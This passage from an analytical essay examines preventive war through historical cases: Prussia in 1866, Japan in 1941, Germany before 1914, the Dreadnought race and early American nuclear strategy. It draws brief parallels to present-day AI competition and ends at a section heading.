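Prussia's infantry had a faster rifle than Austria's. An Austrian soldier normally stood to load, pouring powder down the muzzle, ramming a bullet after it and fitting a percussion cap. A Prussian with a needle gun opened the breech at the rear, pushed in a paper cartridge and closed the bolt. He could fire about five shots a minute, compared with the Austrian's two, and could do so lying down. The Austrian rifle was more accurate at long range, but Austrian tactics relied on massed bayonet charges, which brought the troops into the close range where the needle gun was deadliest.

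Railways gave Prussia its other advantage. It had five lines running towards the frontier with Saxony and Bohemia, while Austria had one from Vienna. Prussia moved 197,000 men and 55,000 horses by rail (Zeng, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence's Martial Turn*), which took about three weeks. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, unloaded his armies along a wide arc and brought them together only on the battlefield, at Königgrätz in Bohemia on 3 July. The Austrians and their Saxon allies lost about 44,000 men there, around half of them taken prisoner, and the Prussians lost about 9,000.

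Neither advantage was new or secret. Prussia adopted the needle gun in 1841 and took about twenty years to equip its infantry with it. The Austrians saw it in action in 1864, when they fought beside the Prussians against Denmark, but they thought it was expensive and feared that soldiers who could fire so fast would waste ammunition. Prussia also had a larger and better trained army after reforms that began around 1860. The balance of power had shifted over decades, but the size of the shift became clear only during the war.

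The German Confederation's founding act of 1815 forbade its members to go to war with each other, but no treaty limited rifles or railways. When the Confederation voted in June 1866 to mobilise against Prussia, Prussia declared it dissolved.

Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, wanted to expel Austria from German politics and put northern Germany under Prussian leadership. His timing depended mainly on diplomacy. In April Italy had agreed to join a war against Austria, but only if it began within three months, and Bismarck had reason to think that France would stay out. There is little sign that he hurried because he expected Prussia's lead in rifles to be short, although it turned out to be. France adopted a breech-loader with about twice the range of Prussia's that same year, and Austria soon began converting its own rifles. But Prussia's industry was growing faster than Austria's,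 and a state in that position ordinarily gains by waiting. Bismarck would have wanted Austria out of Germany even if the balance had stayed as it was, so he attacked to use Prussia's lead.

Austria was the declining power, but it did not attack years earlier, as the logic of preventive war implies it should have, even though its leaders preferred war to giving up their position in Germany. Because their army needed several weeks longer to assemble than Prussia's, they began to mobilise in April, which helped Bismarck to present Austria as the aggressor.

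The Austrians also did not see themselves as clearly the weaker side. Many observers expected them to win, and Napoleon III of France counted on a long war. A state that does not know it has fallen behind will not offer the concessions that might avert an attack. Istomin (2022), in *Innovation Mirage*, treats such misperception as a general cause of war. On this theory, new weapons of any kind are dangerous because they lead rivals to different estimates of the balance of power, raise hopes that quality will make up for numbers, and make states fear that a window of opportunity is closing. Austria in 1866 fits the first of these effects well.

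Railways helped the attacker in 1866 partly because the defender had few of them. Zeng counts four French lines to the front in 1870 and sixteen by 1913, while the German total rose from nine to thirteen. Once both sides could bring up troops quickly, neither could expect railways to deliver victory within weeks.

### Japan in 1941

The United States had begun to build warships on a scale Japan could not match. After the naval treaties limiting both fleets lapsed, Congress approved a series of expansions. An act of July 1940 alone enlarged the planned fleet by about 70 per cent. In December 1941 the US Navy had 343 warships in commission and 344 under construction.

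In 1941, Japan's fleet was about 70 per cent as large as the American one. The Japanese navy expected that ratio to fall to around 50 per cent in 1943, even on the most optimistic view, and to 30 per cent or less in 1944. These forecasts appear in *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a staff history that former Japanese officers prepared after the war, hosted on ibiblio. The officers wrote with hindsight, but the production estimates behind the ratios show a wide gap between the two countries.

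| Japanese navy's estimate | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warships under construction or planned, end of 1941 (tons) | under 320,000 | over 1,900,000 |
| Aircraft production, 1942 | 4,000 (navy only) | 47,900 |
| Aircraft production, 1943 | 8,000 (navy only) | 85,000 |
| Aircraft production, 1944 | 12,000 (navy only) | over 100,000 |

The smaller fleet's disadvantage in battle could be greater than the difference in fleet size. Under Lanchester's square law, a common rule of thumb, the fighting power of a force that can concentrate its fire grows with the square of its size. A fleet 70 per cent as large as the enemy's then has about half the enemy's fighting power (0.7² = 0.49), and a fleet 30 per cent as large has less than a tenth (0.3² = 0.09). Japanese planners had long regarded 70 per cent as the minimum they needed to defeat an American fleet that crossed the Pacific.

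Oil was a more immediate worry. Japan, which had been fighting in China since 1937, produced only about a fifth of the crude oil it used, and in 1936 the United States had supplied two thirds of its oil. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, which gave them bases for attacks on Singapore, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and the British and Dutch supported the measure. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) write in *Growth, Import Dependence and War* that Roosevelt had not intended to stop all oil exports, but that the State Department officials who carried out the policy made the embargo complete.

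Morton's paper *Japan's Decision for War* describes how the embargo divided the government. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the navy's general staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. He doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time, and advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with Washington. Teiichi Suzuki, who headed the board that planned the war economy, expected the blockade to cause Japan's collapse within two years and urged an immediate final decision. Army leaders thought there was enough oil to fight, and doubted that leaving the alliance would change American policy.

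On 6 September, leaders meeting before the emperor agreed to continue negotiations but to be ready for war by the end of October. The prime minister, Prince Fumimaro Konoye, wanted to give way temporarily on the troops in China, but the war minister, General Hideki Tojo, refused. Konoye resigned in mid-October and Tojo replaced him.

At the next conference, on 5 November, the army's chief of staff, Gen Sugiyama, argued explicitly for haste because the balance of power was shifting further against Japan with each day of delay. He said Japan could not keep up with American aircraft production, the defences of the Philippines were improving, and Japan's enemies were coordinating their forces. By spring, the weather would allow fighting in the north, and Japan might have to face the Soviet Union at the same time. The conference set a late-November deadline for diplomacy, and Japan attacked Pearl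 Harbor on 7 December.

A settlement would have been hard to trust. In its last proposal Japan offered to leave southern Indochina at once if the United States supplied it with oil and did not interfere in its negotiations with China. But Washington could have cut off the oil again whenever it liked, and from a stronger position each year. Secretary of State Cordell Hull thought the terms would assure Japan's domination of the Pacific. Some American officers favoured a temporary agreement because delay helped the United States. Brigadier General Leonard Gerow, head of the army's war plans division, wrote that an agreement "would permit us to complete defensive preparations in the Philippines". Sugiyama wanted to attack before those preparations were complete.

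Japan's leaders planned to seize Southeast Asia, fortify it and then negotiate a favourable peace. They did not expect to conquer the United States. The navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, told colleagues it would be hard to have any confidence in victory if the war went into a third year. *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, calls war with the United States and Britain "preposterous" given Japan's national power. In the simple model of preventive war, a state with so poor a chance of winning keeps the peace, but the model assumes that the worst peace can bring is the loss of future benefits. Suzuki was forecasting collapse, and even a bad war could look acceptable by comparison. The alternative was to leave China, which the army would not consider.

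### Shipyards, oil and new technology

New technology had little to do with Japan's decision. Both navies had aircraft carriers, and the United States' superiority was growing because American shipyards and factories could build existing types of ships and aircraft in large numbers.

The timing suggests that oil mattered more than ships. Congress had approved its great naval expansion in July 1940. But according to another staff history on ibiblio, the Japanese navy had completed only an extremely rough study of total war with the United States and Britain by March 1941, and in the first half of that year Japan did not expect such a war soon. By mid-August, within weeks of the embargo, the army and navy had agreed on a broad strategy for one. The naval forecasts then made them reluctant to use up their oil during long negotiations, because Japan would have been weaker when the talks ended.

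Japan was the rising state in 1941, yet it attacked the United States, the leading one, whereas theories of power shifts usually predict that the leading state will attack. Between 1920 and 1938 Japan's industrial output had grown by 6.7 per cent a year, against 1.2 per cent for the United States. Bonfatti and O'Rourke argue that industrial growth made Japan more dependent on imported raw materials, which the leading powers could cut off. In their model, the army that a blockaded country can raise depends on its industrial level multiplied by its own supply of raw materials. If industry grows by half while domestic supplies fall by 40 per cent, the product falls by a tenth (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), so the country becomes weaker in war while it grows richer. The harm a blockade would do to its consumers also grows each year. Both changes give it a reason to fight early.

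The same model explains why such a country might first attack weaker neighbours that have the materials it lacks. Japanese planners estimated that controlling Manchuria, China and Southeast Asia would make Japan self-sufficient in the main strategic commodities apart from nickel. Bonfatti and O'Rourke quote historians who observed that this reasoning was circular in practice. To prepare for war with the Western powers, Japan would move into Indochina for raw materials. The United States would respond with an embargo, and Japan would then have to seize oil in the Dutch East Indies, which meant war with those powers.

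Control over a vital supply can therefore provoke the attack it is meant to discourage. This danger is also relevant to American restrictions on AI chip exports to China. In Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, a leader that gives up its ability to blockade can avert an attack by a rival that is catching up slowly, but if the rival is catching up fast, the leader then has a reason to attack it. Bonfatti and O'Rourke do not claim that import dependence explains the whole Pacific war, and they note that China has become more dependent on imports over three decades without attacking its trading partners.

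### Which premises held

| | Musket Wars | Austria and Prussia, 1866 | Japan, 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New technology shifted power quickly and by a large amount | Yes, once tribes had muskets in the hundreds | Large shift, but built up over decades | Fast and large shift, but from industry and oil |
| 2. The shift favoured one side | Yes, for several years | Yes, Prussia | Yes, the United States |
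| 3. No rule or promise could restrain the winner | Yes, except among kin | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The attacker expected to do better by fighting sooner | Plausible, but no direct evidence | Yes, mainly because of the treaty with Italy | Yes, and its leaders said so |
| 5. The attacker could fight at a cost it would accept | Yes | Yes | Only if the United States settled early |
| Main motive | Using a lead | Using a lead | Stopping a decline |
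| What else explains the war | Revenge, captives, food surpluses | Bismarck's aims in Germany, Austrian overconfidence | The war in China, the army's hold on the government, German victories in Europe |

Only Japan fought mainly to stop its own decline, which no new technology had caused. In New Zealand and Bohemia, where new weapons mattered most, the side that already had them attacked. The three wars suggest that the early holder of a powerful technology can be as dangerous as a rival that fears it, and that a threat to an essential supply can give a state a motive for preventive war even without a new weapon.

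## Germany, Russia and Britain before 1914

Like Japan in 1941, Germany in 1914 faced rivals whose strength was growing faster than its own. Its generals warned that within two or three years it might no longer be able to win, and that August Germany went to war with Russia, France and Britain. Historians still disagree about whether this fear caused the war, affected only its timing, or served as an excuse for conquest.

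The war began with a quarrel in the Balkans. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, with a weapon from a secret society in Serbia. A week later Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it did about Serbia. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia, which saw itself as Serbia's protector, ordered full mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on Russia's ally France two days later. Britain entered the war on 4 August because Germany had invaded Belgium.

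### Russian railways and the German war plan

In peacetime, European armies left most of their trained men at home as reservists. To go to war, a state had to call them up, equip them and take them to the frontier by rail. Russia was slow at this because it had long distances to cover and few railways. One army corps needed about 130 trains, and a double-track line could carry about 32 military trains a day, so moving one corps took up a whole line for about four days. Only eight lines ran from the interior to the western frontier. In 1913 Russia promised France that 800,000 men would be ready to advance on Germany after the fifteenth day of mobilization, but French staff officers doubted that a full offensive could start before the twenty-third.

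The German war plan, named after Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff until the start of 1906, relied on this delay. Schlieffen wanted to send most of the army through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks and then move the troops east by rail. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, kept the main idea. In 1914 he sent seven of Germany's eight armies west and left one to hold East Prussia. If the Russians could arrive in strength a week or two earlier, they might overrun East Prussia and threaten Berlin while most of the German army was still fighting in France.

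For some years after 1905 Russia hardly worried Berlin, because it had lost a war to Japan and was struggling with unrest at home. *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016) attributes Russia's recovery to a run of good harvests after 1909, which calmed the unrest and gave the government money to rearm. In 1910 Russia reorganised its army so that it could mobilise faster. France then offered loans of about 500 million francs a year for railways, on condition that Russia built the military lines within four years. French officers knew the outline of the German plan and wanted Russia to attack early enough to draw German troops away from France.

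Stevenson writes that a railway agreement of December 1913 would allow Russia to move its divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917–18. At that speed, a movement that had taken 26 days would take 20. Russia also planned to enlarge its army under the Great Programme, which its parliament finally approved on 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination at Sarajevo.

| Russian army | 1913 | Planned for 1917 |
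|---|---|---|
| Recruits each year | 450,000 | 585,000 |
| Soldiers in peacetime | 1,280,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Army corps in Europe | 27 | 33 |
| Field guns in each corps | 96 | 108 |

The last two rows together imply over a third more field guns in Europe.

The arms race on land involved very little new technology. Armies had bought magazine rifles and quick-firing field guns before it began, and Stevenson estimates that equipment took less than a quarter of army budgets. Railways had been carrying troops since the 1840s. Mitchell (1992) argues in *The Great Train Race* that railways quickened the competition between states but did not lead directly to war. The balance was shifting because Russia had more men to call up and, with French help, more money for track.

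Germany could not easily respond in kind. It had paid for its army law of 1913 with a one-off wealth tax, which passed only with Socialist votes, and it was running a deficit. France had lengthened military service from two years to three, and Belgium was strengthening the garrisons of Liège and Namur, two fortresses that the German army had to capture quickly. All these measures would take full effect between 1916 and 1918. For the moment the French measure even helped Germany, because France had called up so many recruits at once that two thirds of its soldiers were new. In March 1914 Moltke told the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that the German army was in a relatively strong position.

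### What German leaders said

On 8 December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned Moltke and his leading admirals to the palace. The German ambassador in London had just reported that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, an extract from the diary of Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, records Moltke's response: "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." The navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted to postpone a major war for a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would still not be ready by then and that the army's position would keep worsening, because Germany had less money and its opponents could arm faster.

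Germany finished widening the Kiel Canal for its largest battleships in June 1914, a year and a half after that meeting. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the historian John Röhl's view that Germany had already decided on war in November 1912 and held the meeting to consider postponing it. Müller's diary fits poorly with such a plan, as does the chancellor's absence from the meeting. Müller wrote that the meeting had almost no results, and complained that Moltke had not drawn the obvious conclusion, which was to send Russia or France an ultimatum.

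Moltke returned to the subject in the spring of 1914. Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial Moltke Calls War Without Delay* reports that he told Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, that further delay would lower the chances of success because Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, recalled after the war that Moltke had asked him to work towards an early preventive war, and said he had refused. Bethmann was gloomy rather than eager, and wondered whether it was worth planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway.

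Earlier calls by generals to fight sooner had not led to war. In 1887 the elder Moltke urged a winter attack on Russia, whose army was growing then too, and Bismarck refused. Stevenson finds that the arms race of 1887–93 began much like those before 1870 and 1914, with tense diplomacy, new army laws and a new rifle, but settled into a fairly stable balance. A chief of staff's wish to fight sooner is therefore weak evidence that his government will do so. In July 1914, by contrast, Bethmann could have restrained Austria-Hungary but accepted the risk of war.

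### The case for preventive war

The German historian Fritz Fischer transformed the debate with *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and *War of Illusions* (1969), which drew on government files to argue that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and were willing to fight for it. In his account, Russia's growth helps to explain why they fought in 1914, but they also had other reasons for wanting a war. The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), puts more weight on fear, arguing that great wars usually start when the state with the strongest army expects a steep and lasting decline. In 1914 Germany had the strongest army, but Russia had more than twice Germany's population and was industrialising fast.

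If Russia had stopped growing in 1913, Germany could have safely stayed at peace on Copeland's account, but on Fischer's it might still have attacked once it felt ready. The documents do not settle which account is right, because a leader could say "now rather than later" whether he wanted an empire or feared encirclement. But they do support the claim about timing. Bethmann said later in the war that it had been preventive in a sense, since the generals had told him that they could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. Because of the commitment problem, Russia could hardly have reassured him by promising not to use its new army.

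Some evidence also counts against the preventive reading. Germany had its best chance between 1905 and 1909, when Russia could barely have fought, and did not take it. Copeland's defenders can reply that few people then expected Russia to recover so quickly. It is harder for them to explain why Bethmann spent part of July 1914 hoping to keep the war in the Balkans. He may have been gambling that Russia would give way, as it had over Bosnia in 1909, and reasoning that if it did not, Germany would at least be fighting before 1917. In that case, the forecast made him more willing to risk a war, even if he did not set out to start one.

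Stevenson comes to a similar conclusion. He regards the shift in the military balance as necessary for the war and critical to its timing, though he does not think the evidence proves that German leaders armed to provoke a general war. Railways contributed to the timing because Russia needed years to lay track and Berlin knew of its plans. German officers could therefore see that their country's military position would soon decline, and could estimate roughly when.

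### Belief in the offensive

Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that Europeans feared such shifts too much because they misunderstood modern weapons. Machine guns, repeating rifles and barbed wire had made it much easier to defend ground than to take it, as wars in America, South Africa and Manchuria had shown. But every major army planned to attack, and many officers thought that better guns would help them do it. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove this with arithmetic. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored that a man in a trench is much harder to hit than a man walking towards him.

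Van Evera argues that this belief makes preventive war more likely because it makes small changes in strength seem more important. If attack is easy, a slightly larger army can conquer much more territory, so a state has reason to panic over a slight decline, whereas it can fall some way behind and still be safe if defence is easy. If German leaders had understood how well trenches and machine guns would protect them, they would have been much less alarmed by Russia's extra corps and faster trains, and much less hopeful about attacking France.

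The same belief encouraged preemption. During the July crisis Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Moltke warned Vienna that every hour of delay made things worse. Because the German plan required the capture of Liège within days, Germany could not mobilise and then wait while diplomats talked. Van Evera thinks this hurry left less time to correct mistakes.

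Jack Snyder argues in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) that armies adopted offensive plans, despite the evidence against them, largely because of their own institutional biases. These biases led them to prefer attack even when their governments only wanted security. On this view, a new weapon is dangerous partly because the people who advise the government about it have an interest in interpreting it one way.

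Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects most of this. Drawing on newly available evidence, he argues that German leaders understood modern weapons, expected a long and bloody war, and started it anyway to dominate the continent. He also denies that the Schlieffen plan was their blueprint for quick victory, or that they attacked because they feared their enemies would strike first. The military historian Terence Zuber had already argued that Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum was never a real war plan, though many specialists disagree.

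Some of Moltke's words support Lieber. On 29 July 1914 he warned Bethmann that the coming war would destroy the civilisation of almost all of Europe for decades. But others in Berlin were more optimistic. The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, and the Bavarian envoy reported that the general staff expected to beat France within four weeks. Germany had also built up only small stocks of food and of nitrates for explosives, and a government that firmly expected years of fighting would presumably have stored more. Perhaps the planners hoped for a short war, feared a long one and saw no better choice.

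If Lieber is right, ignorance of technology did not cause the war, and better information about machine guns would not have prevented it. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* applies to AI the common lesson that Germany trusted too much in railways and a quick victory, but that lesson would then rest on a poor example. Lieber's evidence weakens the preventive-war argument less than it weakens Van Evera's, because Moltke seems to have believed that the same terrible war would otherwise come later, on worse terms for Germany.

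### Shared responsibility

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility more widely. Clark describes leaders in Vienna, Belgrade, St Petersburg, Paris and Berlin each taking risks that seemed reasonable to them, without fully understanding how the others would react. He gives particular weight to Russia's support for Serbia and France's support for Russia. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in an essay on the war's origins discussed in an H-Diplo/ISSF review, agrees that Germany fought a preventive war. But he points out that this would not make Germany chiefly responsible if its rivals were thinking the same way, and he finds many examples of similar thinking in Russia and France.

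The French and Russian records give this some support. Stevenson writes that from about 1911 French staff officers became more confident that France and Russia together could win, and that they told the Russians so. In July 1914 the Russian war and navy ministers supported a firm policy. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, may have feared that a newly elected parliament would weaken the three-year service law that autumn, which would have made 1914 a better year for France to fight than 1915. But the two countries' overall position was mostly improving, so they did not need to fight early. Their new confidence mainly made them less willing to back down.

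Clark's reading gives technology a smaller role than the others do, but railways still matter in it. France had financed them to counter the German plan, and Germany then saw them as a threat that might require it to use the plan sooner. Neither side had to want war for this to happen. Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn*, adds that leaders in 1914 tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else, so each could see his own mobilisation as forced on him and his enemy's as a choice.

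These readings can be partly combined. The evidence for a preventive motive is strong for the German army and weaker for the German government. That motive explains why Germany risked war in 1914 better than it explains why Germany wanted more power. The choices of Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia and France then determined whether war followed.

### The Dreadnought race

At sea, a new technology changed the balance much more suddenly. HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy completed in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. It could choose its distance and outshoot any older ship. But most of the world's older battleships were British, so once only ships of the new type counted, Britain's lead fell to one ship. Germany could now hope to catch up in a race it had been losing badly, and it began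 building its own dreadnoughts in 1907.

In 1904, Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy and later the driving force behind the *Dreadnought*, suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German fleet. He meant destroying it in port, without a declaration of war, while it was still small. The word referred to 1807, when Britain bombarded the capital of neutral Denmark and took away the Danish fleet so that Napoleon could not use it. Fisher raised the idea again in 1908. The king is said to have replied that Fisher must be mad, and no government took up the proposal.

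British ministers had good reasons not to attack the German fleet. Parliament and the public would have had to accept an unprovoked attack on a major trading partner. Sinking the ships would have left Germany's army and shipyards intact, so Germany could have retaliated against France and built another fleet, this time with the sympathy of most of Europe.

Above all, Britain could protect its position more safely by building more ships. In 1909, after a scare about the speed of German construction, it decided to order eight dreadnoughts in a single year. Britain raised taxes to pay for them and for old-age pensions, and it did not have to support a large conscript army as well. When war broke out, it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, by one common count. The new technology could have shifted power quickly, but the shift was small because the leading state could afford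 to respond.

Warships were also hard to hide. A battleship took two years or more to build, in yards that foreign attachés could watch, and the German parliament voted on the fleet in public. The British overestimated the German programme in 1909, but they had time to discover their mistake, which led to extra spending rather than war. They would have found Fisher's suggestion harder to dismiss if Germany might have secretly produced a fleet within a few months.

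Germany had considered the danger of a preventive British attack from the beginning. Tirpitz spoke of a "danger zone", the years in which his fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself, and he wanted German diplomacy to stay quiet until those years had passed. Rumours of Fisher's ideas made the danger seem real. In early 1907 a report that "Fisher is coming" caused such alarm in Kiel that some parents kept their children home from school. Germany had no reason to attack first, because its fleet was weaker and would have lost.

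Britain and Germany failed to agree on limits to their naval race. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, neither would accept terms that put it at a disadvantage, and Tirpitz was able to block any compromise, including one that the British war minister, Richard Haldane, explored in Berlin in February 1912. The race slowed anyway. In the winter of 1911–12 Germany decided to give its army priority over its battleships, because it could not afford to race Britain at sea and France and Russia on land.

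Stevenson considers the naval race a major reason why the British government and public accepted war with Germany, and he thinks German leaders may have been readier to fight in 1914 because they expected the ratio of capital ships to get worse for them. The *Dreadnought* had exposed Britain to a sudden loss of power, but Britain recovered its lead by building more ships, while Germany had no comparable way to match Russia's manpower and railways.

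## Nuclear weapons: a large power shift without a great-power war

Britain never acted on Fisher's idea of destroying a rival's fleet in port, partly because it could afford to build more ships. After 1945 some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build atomic bombs, and they had a stronger case than Fisher. Until August 1949 the United States was the only country with the bomb, so the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. American leaders expected to lose this monopoly to a state they increasingly regarded as an enemy, and nobody could stop Moscow from building bombs or hold it to a promise once it had them.

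Nearly all the conditions that the preventive-war argument requires were therefore present. Yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union either before or after the first Soviet bomb test on 29 August 1949. This is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that large shifts in power end in war.

The Soviet Union suddenly lost relative power in 1945, but the shift had already happened, so an attack could not have prevented it. Stalin instead sped up the Soviet bomb project and kept a large army in Europe.

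### A monopoly with few bombs

American atomic forces were much weaker during the monopoly than most people thought. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
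| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 |

Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers, such as 235 weapons for 1949, but the 1993 figures are the official ones.

In mid-1948 the United States kept all fifty of its atomic bombs unassembled. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. The fifty bombs had a combined yield of 1.25 million tons of TNT. In the Second World War, American and British aircraft dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs on Germany and occupied Europe, and Germany fought on until armies overran it. The comparison is rough, since atomic bombs would have done their damage in days instead of years, but it suggests why few planners expected fifty of them to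 win a war.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) finds that American planners treated the bomb mainly as a better way to destroy factories. In their first plan for war with the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946, bombers would attack from Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for a possible invasion. They expected Soviet troops to overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime.

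In May 1949 a committee of officers reported on the likely effects of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. They thought it would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. They still valued the attack as the only way to do serious damage quickly. The historian David Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, assumed in their next emergency war plan that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

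Stalin does not seem to have been much intimidated either. In June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, he cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

### Calls for an attack or an ultimatum

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, thought the only acceptable outcomes were an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or a monopoly for the United States and its allies. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), he suggested as early as September 1945 that the United States consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the army's air forces, said a few months later that the only defence against an atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts".

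Others preferred an ultimatum. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to destroy their cities if they refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. An ultimatum might have achieved its aim without fighting, but only if the United States was ready to attack after a refusal. Even if Moscow had agreed, the agreement would have required inspectors who could find a hidden bomb project in the world's largest country.

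Several officers blurred the distinction between preemption and prevention. In 1947 a board that had studied atomic tests at Bikini Atoll urged Congress to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs marked that recommendation for the president's attention and acknowledged that the decision was his. General Orvil Anderson went further in a report on the bombing of Japan, arguing that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant to destroy the United States, so destroying that force would be defence. His definition would make almost any preventive attack on a hostile state's weapons programme count as self-defence.

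The debate became public in August 1950, two months into the Korean War. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing even to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Days later Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bomb sites within a week if ordered to. The air force chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* reported that ordinary Americans went on talking about preventive war after Truman had silenced officials.

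The advocates of an attack held senior posts but were few. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, later recalled that preventive war was a live issue before 1950 among "a very small but earnest minority". Many of the most outspoken advocates belonged to the air force, which would have received more money and a larger role under their strategy.

### What NSC-68 said

The first Soviet test led Truman to order a review of American strategy. Officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department completed the resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, in April 1950. It compared four courses: continuing as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of strength. *NSC 68* predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a damaging surprise atomic attack within four or five years, and named 1954 as the year of danger if American programmes did not change.

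NSC-68 took the case for war with the Soviet Union seriously. Supporters of war argued that Moscow was already at war with the West in all but name, and that democracies might never mobilise their full strength except in a war. NSC-68 called the second argument powerful "in the light of history" but rejected war for three main reasons. First, atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and its armies could still take most of Europe and Asia. Second, many people at home and abroad would find a surprise attack repugnant and doubt that it was just. Third, even after a victory, the United States would have to build a stable international order out of ruined and resentful countries.

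The drafters rejected preventive war but accepted preemption. If a Soviet attack was on its way or about to begin, the United States should strike first if possible. They also noted that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority to force agreements on Moscow, which ruled out an ultimatum.

NSC 68 recommended the build-up instead. In the spring of 1950, the government had asked for less than $13 billion for the armed services. Truman signed the paper that September, while American troops were fighting in Korea, and in 1951 the figure exceeded $60 billion. Part of the increase paid for the Korean War, but most went to a general expansion of American forces. The United States, like Britain after 1906, responded to the loss of a technological lead by spending more on its military.

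### Preventive war as an issue in the early 1950s

Trachtenberg, the historian who regards the First World War as a German preventive war, argued in a 1988–89 article, *A "Wasting Asset"*, that the issue remained open after Truman's firm public stand in 1950. He found that concern about the shifting nuclear balance influenced American policy until about 1954, and that officials discussed preventive war far more seriously than most scholars had thought.

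He argues that American leaders were cautious in 1950 and 1951 because they thought they would do badly in a general war before rearmament took effect, which helps explain why they did not widen the Korean War after China entered it. By 1953 the United States had the new weapons, and the Eisenhower administration was more willing to consider using them in Korea. But officials expected this advantage to shrink again as the Soviet Union built more bombs, especially after it tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953.

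Eisenhower himself raised the question that autumn, in his letter to Dulles about the cost of the arms race. If that cost became unbearable, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether their duty to later generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that the government consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to the country's founding principles. Eisenhower told reporters in August 1954 that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and around the turn of the year he approved a policy that ruled it out.

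*Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012) discusses a later book in which Trachtenberg develops these ideas. Richard Betts praises him for admitting that the documents had changed his mind about how common preventive motives were, but thinks he is a little too sympathetic to those motives. Robert Jervis doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg portrays them, since they often improvise under pressure. A president who considers war in a private letter may be thinking through an argument before he rejects it. The documents are good evidence that the preventive motive existed at the highest level, but weaker evidence that the United States came close to acting on it.

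### Why the United States did not attack

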